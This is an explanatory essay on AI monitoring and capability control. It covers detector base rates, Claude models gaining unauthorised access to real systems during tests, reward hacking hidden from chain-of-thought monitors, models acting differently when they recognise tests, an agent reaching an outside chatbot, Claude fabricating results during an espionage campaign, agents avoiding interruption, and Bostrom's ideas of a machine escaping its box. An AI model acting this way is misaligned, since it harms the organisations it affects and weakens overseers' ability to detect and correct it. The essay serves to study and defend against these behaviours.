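In 2021 the survey still described this baseline as hard to beat. But it suits systems that choose from a fixed list, and a chatbot can assign high probability to the next word of a poisoning recipe. Developers of language models now rely more on detectors trained for the purpose, including the screening classifiers that protect Claude, and on other language models that read a conversation or an agent's log and judge whether something is wrong. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. Someone still has to decide how suspicious a case must be before a person looks at it.

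### When harm is rare

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose that 10 of every million conversations with a chatbot are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The expected numbers of true and false alarms are

$$10 \times 0.95 = 9.5 \quad\text{and}\quad 999{,}990 \times 0.001 \approx 1{,}000.$$

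So about 1,000 false alarms surround 9 or 10 true ones, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred is right.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of conversations is harmful, and the true and false alarm rates are $t$ and $f$, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If a developer tested the same detector on a set in which half the conversations were harmful, 99.9% of its alarms would be right. A company could truthfully advertise that figure, but staff reviewing alarms from real use could not rely on it. One of Hendrycks and Gimpel's measures also depends on how common the target cases are, so they listed the score a detector would get by guessing at random.

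For half of its alarms in real use to be right, a single detector could flag only about one in 105,000 harmless conversations, roughly a hundredth of this detector's rate. Adding a second check is usually easier. If that check keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 9 true alarms and 10 false ones remain. About half of the remaining alarms are then right, and staff read 19 conversations instead of about 1,010. However, the two checks together catch 90% of the harmful conversations instead of 95%.

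The calculation assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently. If both respond to the word "poison", the second will also flag many of the toxicology students whom the first flagged. If it flagged 30% of the false alarms, 300 would remain, and only 3% of the final flags would be right. A second check is more useful if it uses different evidence, such as the account's history.

### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

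Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a real search of this kind. Staff scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July 2026.

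The scan missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that assesses dangerous abilities and behaviour in AI models. They found a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed since January.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

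The second check had to be much more selective than the one in the chatbot example. If Claude had wrongly flagged 1% of the 9.2 million transcripts, staff would have had 92,000 to read. To keep that number to 1,000, Claude could wrongly flag only one in 9,200.

The search found the four known incidents again, which is encouraging but weak evidence that there were no more. A search with a 50% chance of catching each incident, independently of the others, would still have about a 6% chance of catching all four. Its designers also already knew what those four looked like.

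The first search missed the January incident because it didn't cover the relevant transcripts, so a better detector would not have helped. monika_j and Hobbhahn put coverage first in their list of what a developer should be able to show about its monitoring, meaning that monitors run wherever agents work inside the company. They also say that the monitors should be able to detect an agent running outside the developer's control, and that the developer should have reason to trust the monitors.

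### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers often reward a programming model for passing automatic tests. Suppose the hospital wants a program that schedules appointments, and tests it on ten sample days. A model might write a program that recognises those days and prints the expected answers, so that it passes every test but fails in real use. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is a form of inadvertent harm because nobody wanted a program that cheats. The cheating may be hard to spot in thousands of lines of code, but the model may have described it plainly in its chain of thought.

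METR used this method before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also asked OpenAI a list of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

*Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?* (2025) compared monitors that read only a model's chain of thought with monitors that saw only its actions. The models carried out a harmful side task alongside their ordinary work. When nobody had told them to conceal their reasoning, the chain-of-thought monitors caught about 96–98% of the cases, while the action monitors caught 8–20%. The test favoured chain-of-thought monitoring because the models had a definite harmful task to reason about. A model that picks up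 a habit of cheating during training may have nothing so explicit to write down.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2026) tested that harder case by training models with faulty rewards, which a model could earn by cheating. The tasks involved writing code, producing answers of a certain length, or satisfying another language model that acted as judge. The experiment compared the results with control models, and a separate model read each chain of thought for signs of cheating.

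Models given faulty rewards cheated at least 59% of the time on coding and at least 93% of the time on the length and judge tasks. Control models cheated 5% of the time on average, and never on the length and judge tasks.

The researchers scored the monitors with a measure called g-mean², which in its usual form is

$$\text{true alarm rate} \times (1 - \text{false alarm rate}).$$

A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags cases by tossing a coin scores 0.25. The detector in the chatbot example would score 0.95, so a high score doesn't guarantee that most alarms are right when harm is rare. In this experiment, every model scored low on every task.

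Some chains of thought described doing the task properly while the model cheated in its output, and others shrank to a phrase such as "Output code". On coding tasks, the monitor did catch the cheating when two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, kept writing long chains of thought that included a draft of the program. In some repeat runs with a different random start, the same two models stopped writing these long chains. A developer therefore can't assume that a monitor that worked on one model will work on the next, even after training both in the same way. The experiment doesn't show how often commercial training has this effect, because the researchers chose rewards they knew to be faulty.

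Evidence from real incidents is more encouraging. Rein (2026) observes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that AI agents that recently hacked other companies left a lot of evidence in their reasoning and in computer logs. But an alarm prevents little harm if nobody is ready to act on it. In a case at OpenAI that Rein links to, an agent reached an outside chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent's run didn't end for another two and a half hours.

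These cases may also give too favorable an impression. People learn about incidents mostly from the traces they leave, so any that left none would be missing from the list.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Tests are often tidier than real life. If an agent finds the answers to its task in a file named "answers", with no other work in the folder, the situation looks staged. A monitor can sometimes detect evaluation awareness because the model writes in its chain of thought that it is probably in a test.

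Suppose a model cheats on 5% of real jobs but on only 1% of jobs that it recognises as tests, and that it recognises 80% of tests. The testers will measure a cheating rate of

$$0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 5\% = 1.8\%,$$

which is little more than a third of the real figure. They could discard every test in which the chain of thought mentions being tested. If the model mentions it in half of the tests it recognises, the measured rate rises only to 2.3%, because the other half remain in the sample.

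Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The report's assessment of misalignment relies partly on tests, so this uncertainty also affects its conclusion.

The four hacking incidents involved the opposite confusion. Claude's instructions described a simulation, but the organisations it broke into were real. A model that treats its actions in a test as harmless can do damage if the testers are wrong about what it can reach.

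Monitoring a system in real use avoids the problem of unrealistic tests because the cases are real. But it detects harm later than testing does, sometimes after a patient has taken the wrong dose.

### METR's judgement of Anthropic's monitoring

AI companies also use their strongest models internally, sometimes long before selling them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were heavily using a model known only as Model 2, which is more capable than Claude Mythos 5, to write software and generate training data. A fault in such a model could affect its successors before any customer had seen the model.

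The Risk Report describes automated monitors that review this internal work afterward and classifiers that can block some actions as they happen. In an earlier assessment, which METR examined in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not negligible. In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low".

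In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

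This agreement is worrying. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do much harm, it will rise as they improve, unless monitoring and other safeguards improve too. Readers of the public version had less reason for concern than METR did, because they hadn't seen the examples.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review, which they described as relatively lightweight, solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms for future reviews. For a closer check, monika_j and Hobbhahn propose placing independent evaluators inside AI companies to test the companies' claims. A first pilot with OpenAI is under way.

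### A spying campaign run through Claude

Deliberate misuse can leave a pattern even when each request looks harmless. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of intrusions succeeded.

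People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

Individual requests revealed little because the attackers claimed to work for cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defences, and their software divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any person could type them.

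Over the next ten days, Anthropic's investigators worked out how far the operation extended. They banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. They used Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data. Afterwards, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect such attacks earlier.

By then the monitoring had missed the successful break-ins. The attackers appear to have passed their access to other teams, and banning an account doesn't close a back door in a victim's network. Anthropic doesn't give a date for the first attack, so outsiders can't tell whether detection took days or months.

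Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work. This slowed the attackers down because they had to check its results.

When the report appeared, some security researchers criticised it for giving no technical indicators, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other organisations could look for in their own records. The criticism is fair. The public report also names no victims, although Anthropic says it shared information with those affected and with industry partners. Some critics also doubted that the attack was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed.

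How autonomous Claude was depends on the measure. In one sequence in the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Claude therefore accounted for 86% or more of the working time, but the person decided whether the attack went ahead. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how readers understand the episode, and it ends the report by arguing that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence. These points don't make the account false, but outsiders have so far had to take most of it on trust.

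Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the group's use of Claude. If the group also used another company's model, only that company could have noticed, and if it ran an open-weight model on its own computers, nobody was monitoring that use.

### The privacy cost

False alarms waste staff time and expose innocent people's conversations to strangers. At the rates in the base-rate example, a service with a billion conversations a day would wrongly flag about a million of them. Even if a program made the second check, staff would still read about 10,000 harmless conversations a day.

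A detector for poisoning would flag toxicology students, crime novelists and people thinking of suicide, whose conversations may be among the most private on the service. If a patient thinks a nurse will read her questions, she may not ask the hospital's chatbot whether an illegal drug she has taken is safe to combine with her prescription. If the combination makes her ill, monitoring will have contributed to an inadvertent harm that doesn't appear in the logs, because she never asked.

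A company can reduce the intrusion by having software read conversations first, removing names before staff see them, and limiting who may look. Monitoring for patterns of use is harder to make private because it links conversations to one another and to accounts. The espionage campaign continued across sessions over several days, so a company that deleted its records every night would have had more trouble seeing the pattern.

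Searching for inadvertent harm can intrude less on privacy than searching for deliberate harm. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, the sources it listed included its own tests, training environments and agents' logs. A company can learn a good deal about a model's faults from such sources without reading customers' conversations, but it can't learn what real criminals are doing that way. As models recognise tests more often, companies also need more evidence from real use to find inadvertent faults.

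The hospital could keep its chatbot's records for a week instead of a year. That would protect patients who asked about something embarrassing, but if the hospital discovered a wrong dose a month later, it could not find out who else had received it.

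## Capability control: limiting what a system can do and who can use it

Monitoring often reveals a wrong dose or a break-in only after it has happened. Capability control acts earlier by taking away the means of doing harm, whatever the system's goals or its user's intentions. If a hospital's medicines chatbot has no connection to the pharmacy's computer, it can't order a fatal dose by mistake, and a poisoner can't trick it into ordering one.

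In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described two ways to prevent a machine far more intelligent than people from harming them: capability control, which limits what the machine can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. His four methods of capability control were boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires.

### Bostrom's four methods

A company that builds such a machine to design new drugs could box it, which means confining it. The company could keep the machine in a sealed room with no internet connection or robotic arms, inside a metal mesh in case it found a way to send radio signals with its own circuits. It could also restrict the machine's answers, in the extreme case to "yes" or "no". Bostrom likes physical boxing because it is simple and unlikely to make matters worse, though it may give people false confidence. The weak point is the staff who read the answers, because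 a clever machine could trick them into letting it out, as Danaher notes in his summary for the IEET. Isolating the machine completely would remove this weakness, but then nobody could use its designs.

Incentive methods arrange the machine's surroundings so that cooperation serves its goals. A firm that cares only about profit may still obey the law because a court can fine it, but this stops working if the firm becomes stronger than the court. Bostrom also considers a machine built to want secret strings of numbers. Its makers hand these out one at a time while it behaves, and destroy them if it tries to steal them. The first string is worth 99% of everything the machine could ever gain, the second is worth 99% of what remains, and so on. Say the machine believes that cooperating gives it a better than 99% chance of the next string, while rebelling gives it at most 98%. As a share of everything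 it could still gain, the next string is then worth

$$\text{more than } 0.99 \times 0.99 \approx 98.0\% \quad\text{or}\quad \text{at most } 0.98 \times 0.99 \approx 97.0\%.$$

All the later strings together are worth only 1%, so the machine would gain little from a long-term plot. But the scheme works only if the machine expects people to keep rewarding it and if those people can tell good work from bad. If it expects them to make mistakes, seizing the whole supply of strings may look safer.

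Stunting means limiting the machine's intellect, for example by giving it slow hardware, little memory or information about only one subject. A heavily stunted machine is no more useful than ordinary software, while a lightly stunted one may find a way round its limits. Limiting the information a machine is given may also fail to limit what it knows. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent machine given only facts about peptide chemistry could infer a good deal about the instruments chemists use and the societies that built them.

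A tripwire is a test that shuts the machine down if it detects a sign of danger, such as an attempt to escape confinement, a sudden jump in ability or a suspicious change in the machine's internal workings. A company might install a fake network socket that triggers a shutdown if the machine tries to use it. Bostrom points out that a tripwire achieves nothing if impatient managers switch the machine back on.

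He regards all four methods as temporary aids that may work while engineers are still developing a machine. He doubts that people could contain a superintelligence indefinitely, so they would eventually have to give it acceptable goals. *Superintelligence 13*, a post for a reading group on the book, adds that an unrestrained machine built by someone less careful may overtake a contained one. Capability control would then only provide more time, much as slowing down research would. The post acknowledges that this may be too pessimistic, since a contained machine might do enough useful work to help its makers reach a more stable position.

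The post also quotes a reviewer, Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had neglected the obvious remedy of cutting the power, at the power station if necessary. That would work on a machine in one known building, but not on an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied.

Today's systems are weaker than the machine Bostrom had in mind, so limits on them are more likely to hold. Developers already use versions of his methods. Filtering a model's training data is a kind of stunting, and running an agent on an isolated computer is a kind of boxing. Developers also restrict who may use a model, which isn't on Bostrom's list because his four methods were meant for a machine that might act against its developers.

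### Removing knowledge

The developer of the hospital's chatbot could try to make it ignorant of poisons. The most careful public test of this idea, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), is about biology. The researchers trained several language models of 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, and removed hazardous material from the training data of some of them.

Their filter has up to two stages. A program first searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. The rest are flagged, and a small classifier checks them and discards those it classifies as hazardous. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, about one in twelve of all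 documents. Using the classifier keeps more of the data, since it cleared nearly half of the flagged documents in the data for the final phase of training. The whole filter took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The researchers measured what the models knew with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons. The questions are harmless, and a high score doesn't show that a model could help make a weapon. Someone who knew no biology could also score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side.

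On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but still answered some questions correctly, through remaining knowledge or guessing. Their scores did not appear to drop on tests of common sense, reading and subjects other than biology.

For an open-weight model, the more important test is whether someone can restore the removed knowledge by retraining it. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on the hazardous documents for 10,000 steps, using about 305 million tokens (words or parts of words), and the models still resisted. The attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. This resistance is impressive compared with earlier safeguards, which attackers could undo within a few hundred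 steps, but it is little evidence of how the models would hold up against an attacker with $100,000.

Those earlier safeguards mostly rely on unlearning, in which a developer trains a model normally, then tries to suppress part of what it has learned. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with one of the best such methods, circuit breaking. Circuit breaking trains small additions to the model so that hazardous text produces scrambled activations, while activations for harmless text stay nearly the same.

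| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | Lower scores than the unfiltered model | Slightly lower still |
| Retraining on hazardous biology | Resists for 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia articles | No knowledge returns | Quickly stops working |
| Passage containing the answer supplied with the question | Fails | Resists |
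| Retraining and a supplied passage together | Fails | Fails |

The third test matters for inadvertent harm because a company might retrain an open-weight model on its own harmless documents and accidentally remove the safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier researchers who think that later training usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves them in place. That would explain why suppressed abilities come back so easily. There is much less to recover in a model that was never trained on the hazardous papers.

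But a filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. When shown a paper's summary, filtered models answered questions about it as well as ordinary models did. An agent that can search the web could therefore find much of what its developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model may add little in that case, because a person could use the same search engine. This is more reassuring for facts anyone can look up than for a plan the model assembles from fifty papers. Using both methods gave the best protection, though retraining the model and also giving it a passage to read still defeated it. The researchers also tried teaching models false biology and found no convincing benefit.

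The experiment also doesn't show how a much larger model would behave. The 6.9-billion-weight models were too small to work out many of the missing facts. A more capable model might reconstruct some of them from ordinary biology, which is a more modest version of Bostrom's objection about peptide chemistry. Even so, the *Singapore Consensus* describes filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a model after its release.

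This protection would have another drawback for the hospital. Information about fatal doses is dual-use, meaning it serves both good and bad purposes, so a filter that hides it from the poisoner also hides it from nurses who treat overdoses. For models that companies host themselves, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could train the model without the dangerous material, keep that material in a separate database, and let the model consult it only when serving trusted users. The model's ability to use supplied information, which is a weakness in an open-weight model, would then be useful.

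### An assistant that can draft but not send

Filtering limits what a model knows, but with agents it is often easier to limit what they can do, as California did when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways. The companion report on agents in the *Singapore Consensus* lists ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The first is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task.

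Suppose an AI assistant handles email for a clerk who books hospital appointments. A doctor is ill, so the clerk asks the assistant to tell Tuesday's patients that their clinic is cancelled. The assistant opens the wrong list and addresses the message to 400 patients who should come in on Thursday. If it can send email, some of them will miss treatment, but if it can only write drafts, the message stays in a folder until the clerk looks at it. Any harm would be inadvertent, and the restriction works even if nobody finds out why the assistant chose the wrong list.

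The hospital has to enforce the restriction outside the model, for example by having the mail server block everything sent from the assistant's account. If it only adds "never send an email" to the assistant's instructions, the model may misunderstand or ignore them. The hospital also has to look for indirect ways of sending information. An assistant that can add events to a calendar may email everyone it invites. One that can create a forwarding rule can pass on every future message without sending anything itself, and one that can open web pages can put a patient's name into a web address it visits. Bostrom's metal mesh was also a precaution against a channel that designers might overlook.

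The restriction also helps against deliberate harm, because the mail server blocks the assistant from sending email whether the cause is a mistake or an attack. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. An email to the clerk might include, in white text on a white background, an order to forward the last ten test results to a stranger. An assistant that can only draft might write the message, but the clerk would see that it was strange and addressed to someone unknown.

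Requiring a clerk to approve an AI assistant's messages works only if she reads the drafts. Suppose a hospital's assistant writes 200 drafts a day and gets two of them wrong. A clerk who catches nine in ten of the bad drafts lets one through every five days. After a few months of nearly always pressing "send", she may catch only half and let one through every day. At 15 seconds per draft, checking also takes her 50 minutes a day. The hospital could save most of that time by letting the assistant send standard reminders to one patient at a time and requiring approval for anything with an attachment or more than five recipients. The clerk could then concentrate on the messages that could do the most harm.

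Before allowing even that, the hospital could try the assistant in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the computer system where its actions have no outside effects. The assistant would see a copied mailbox with invented patients, and a dummy mail server would record each message without delivering it. This only works if the sandbox is really isolated. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude broke into real organisations because somebody had connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet.

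Another of the ten principles is interruptibility, which means that people can stop an agent while it is working. Stopping the assistant after it has sent 150 of 400 wrong messages helps the other 250 patients, but the clerk needs a record of the 150 to phone them. An agent may also learn to avoid interruptions if its training rewards only finished tasks. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved in 2016 that a broad class of learning agents can learn to be indifferent to whether anyone presses their off switch. But an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the switch working, and might disable it by accident while doing something else.

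The companion report adds that no single organisation can make agents safe. In the email case, the developer trains the model, the hospital sets its permissions, and the mail provider decides which permissions exist. If the provider offers only "full access" or "no access", the hospital can't limit the assistant to drafting emails without sending them. According to the report, good tools already exist for some of the ten principles, but researchers are still working on methods for groups of agents that work together.

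### One model under two sets of safeguards

A hospital can limit an assistant to drafting because it knows what the assistant is for. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what each person will use it for, so it may instead give different people different levels of access. Anthropic has done this with its most capable models.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release of its Mythos model, and gave access to only a handful of organisations. Less than three months later it released a public version, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the two products the company launched on 9 June, both of which used the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, but a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered questions that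 touched on certain dangerous subjects. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure.

Handing a question to an older, weaker model restricts users less than refusing to answer. A student who asks how a virus enters a cell still gets an answer, though perhaps not the best one available, and someone planning an attack gets no more help than the older model would give. Anthropic said the switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. The rate varies widely between users. A biologist may run into the safeguard every day, while someone who uses the model to plan holidays will hardly ever notice it.

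*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Toxicologists would therefore gain little from the change, although they probably have more good uses for the model than most people.

The current versions appeared on 9 November. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic again describes one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable 5.2 has strong protections on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 lacks these protections, and only authorised organisations can use it, as Gangwar (2026) explains in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*. Organisations that do useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply through one of two verification programmes.

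This arrangement mainly defends against deliberate misuse. A defender looking for a flaw in a water pump's software may ask the same question as an attacker, and checking who is asking can sometimes tell them apart when a classifier can't.

Restricting a model to verified users reduces misuse largely by reducing the number of people with access. To use invented figures, if one person in 10,000 would use the model for a serious attack, a public service with 100 million users has 10,000 such people, while a programme that admits 1,000 organisations with 50 users each has five. Real checks should lower that number further, because they don't choose organisations at random. Still, five people with an unguarded model could do a great deal of damage, and an outsider could steal an authorised employee's password. Verified users therefore need monitoring too, perhaps more than the public does.

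Access control is much less effective at preventing inadvertent harm than deliberate harm. Staff at a verified hospital can still get an answer from the model with the wrong drug dose, and they may trust it more because the hospital had to qualify for access.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government overrode the company's decision about who could use them. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw both models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

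A jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted the export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the restored Fable 5 has a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier provides good protection, but only against this one known attack.

The withdrawal could reach every user only because Anthropic ran both models itself. Export controls couldn't have recalled copies of an open-weight model.

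The withdrawal was also blunt, taking Mythos 5 away from network defenders for 19 days because of a weakness in the public version's safeguards. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how much harm the jailbreak could have done and how much work the defenders lost, and neither is public. Withdrawing Fable 5 alone, or having the weaker model answer all of Fable 5's cybersecurity questions until the classifier was ready, might have been less disruptive. Officials may have had reasons they could not disclose, but customers and competitors still need to know what would lead to another withdrawal.

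An executive order of June 2026 explicitly states that it does not require a licence, but an analysis published by Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Developers would struggle to plan around such a system without knowing its rules.

Private control has the opposite problem, because Anthropic both decides which laboratories count as beneficial and profits from selling them access. It may be too generous to a large customer, or too slow to consider an unpaid volunteer who maintains software that thousands of hospitals use. Large organisations have staff to fill in applications, so verification will probably favour them even if the criteria don't mention size. Rules for access to dangerous AI could borrow some features of the licences that governments already give hospitals to keep morphine, such as published criteria, a deadline for decisions and an appeal to someone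 other than the seller.

### Capping overall capability

These restrictions all apply to existing models, whereas a cap would stop developers from building models above a certain level of ability, at least until they had better safeguards. If no model can break into a power company's network, none can do so by accident during a test, and no criminal can use one to do it.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would move as safety improved, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation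 of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", The Rupture Brief reports in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

A limit needs a measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed one eight days earlier, based on how well a model predicts text after pre-training and before any later training. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every fragment of text that might come next. If it gave the fragments that did come next the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n$, its loss is

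$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{and its perplexity is } e^{L}.$$

A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI measures loss on its own computer code, which it keeps out of its training data. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models gave the right fragment rose from 37% to 47%.

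Limiting a model's loss has some advantages over limiting the computing power used to train it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on loss would account for that improvement, which a limit on computing power would miss.

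Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it has serious drawbacks as a limit, because it misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

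Two of OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o and o1, show the first drawback. The Rupture Brief reports that both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5, respectively, on Anthropic's capability index. The difference arose after pre-training, so a limit on loss would not have distinguished between them. A company that had reached the limit could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which reward hacking arises. Kaplan warns that such training may be more dangerous.

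A company could game this measure by leaving most code out of pre-training and teaching the model to program afterwards. The model would predict code badly when the company measured its loss, but write code well by the time customers used it. Companies also can't compare their results, because each measures loss on its own private code. They could all use the same test text, but then they would have to keep it secret from the people who train the models.

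Kaplan's post raises the idea of independent evaluators working inside the companies. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes tracking three other things: how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These measures would give more information about the danger that worries Kaplan most, AI that improves itself without human oversight. But they would be harder to turn into a single limit, and outsiders would have to rely on the company's records.

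OpenAI's two essays don't mention an outside verifier. This is a serious gap, because a company can misreport even a perfect measurement.

### Rivals who do not comply

Verification matters because a company can gain by secretly exceeding an agreed limit. For example, two companies might each have to decide whether to stop at the limit. If both stop, each gains 5 units. If one secretly continues, it gains 8 and the other gains 2. If both continue, each gains 3. Each company therefore gains more by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both stopped than if both continued.

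Now add an inspector and a penalty of 4 for breaking the agreement. If the inspector catches a violation with probability $q$, a company that continues while its rival stops can expect

$$8 - 4q,$$

which is less than 5 only if $q$ is more than 75%. If $q$ is 80%, stopping is the better choice even when the rival continues. With an inspector who catches only half of all violations, the agreement fails unless the penalty is larger. Companies may also stop for other reasons, including the fear that their own model is dangerous, as OpenAI's pause in September suggests. That is easier to do for a few weeks than for several years while a competitor wins their customers.

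The objection in *Superintelligence 13*, that somebody less careful may build an unrestrained machine, applies to every form of capability control. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't bind a company that never signed it. If one developer filters its training data, another may publish a model trained on unfiltered data.

How much this weakens a restriction depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. The hospital's draft-only assistant protects its patients from wrongly addressed messages even if every other hospital lets its assistant send messages on its own, because the danger comes from the hospital's own system. Restrictions on the best models, by contrast, hinder a poisoner only as long as the alternatives are worse, which may not be long because open-weight models are only months behind.

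The delay can still be useful. If a developer waits six months before letting the public use its model to find software flaws, defenders with access to Mythos can look for those flaws first. But the owner of a hospital network has to install the repairs within that time, and finding a flaw in an old infusion pump doesn't help if the manufacturer no longer issues updates.

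## Whether the three subfields cover the technical work

The usual list of technical subfields omits some useful work. For example, if a manufacturer no longer updates an old infusion pump, a hospital can still disconnect it from the network and keep spares. Both measures would protect patients from an attacker who used AI to find a flaw in the pump, but neither makes an AI system more robust, monitors one or limits what one can do. People who divide the field differently have included part of the omitted work.

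### Where the list came from

The list of robustness, monitoring and capability control seems to come from Wikipedia. A February 2024 copy of its article *AI alignment* calls alignment a subfield of AI safety, then adds, "Other subfields of AI safety include robustness, monitoring, and capability control." A March 2026 copy has the same sentence, with a footnote to a September 2018 post by DeepMind's safety team. But the title of that post names a different set of areas: specification, robustness and assurance.

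The terms cannot be traced further, but Wikipedia's editors probably combined them from several sources. In May 2023, Wikipedia's separate article on *AI safety* listed robustness, monitoring and alignment, which are three of the four areas in the 2021 agenda by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues. "Capability control" is Bostrom's term from *Superintelligence*.

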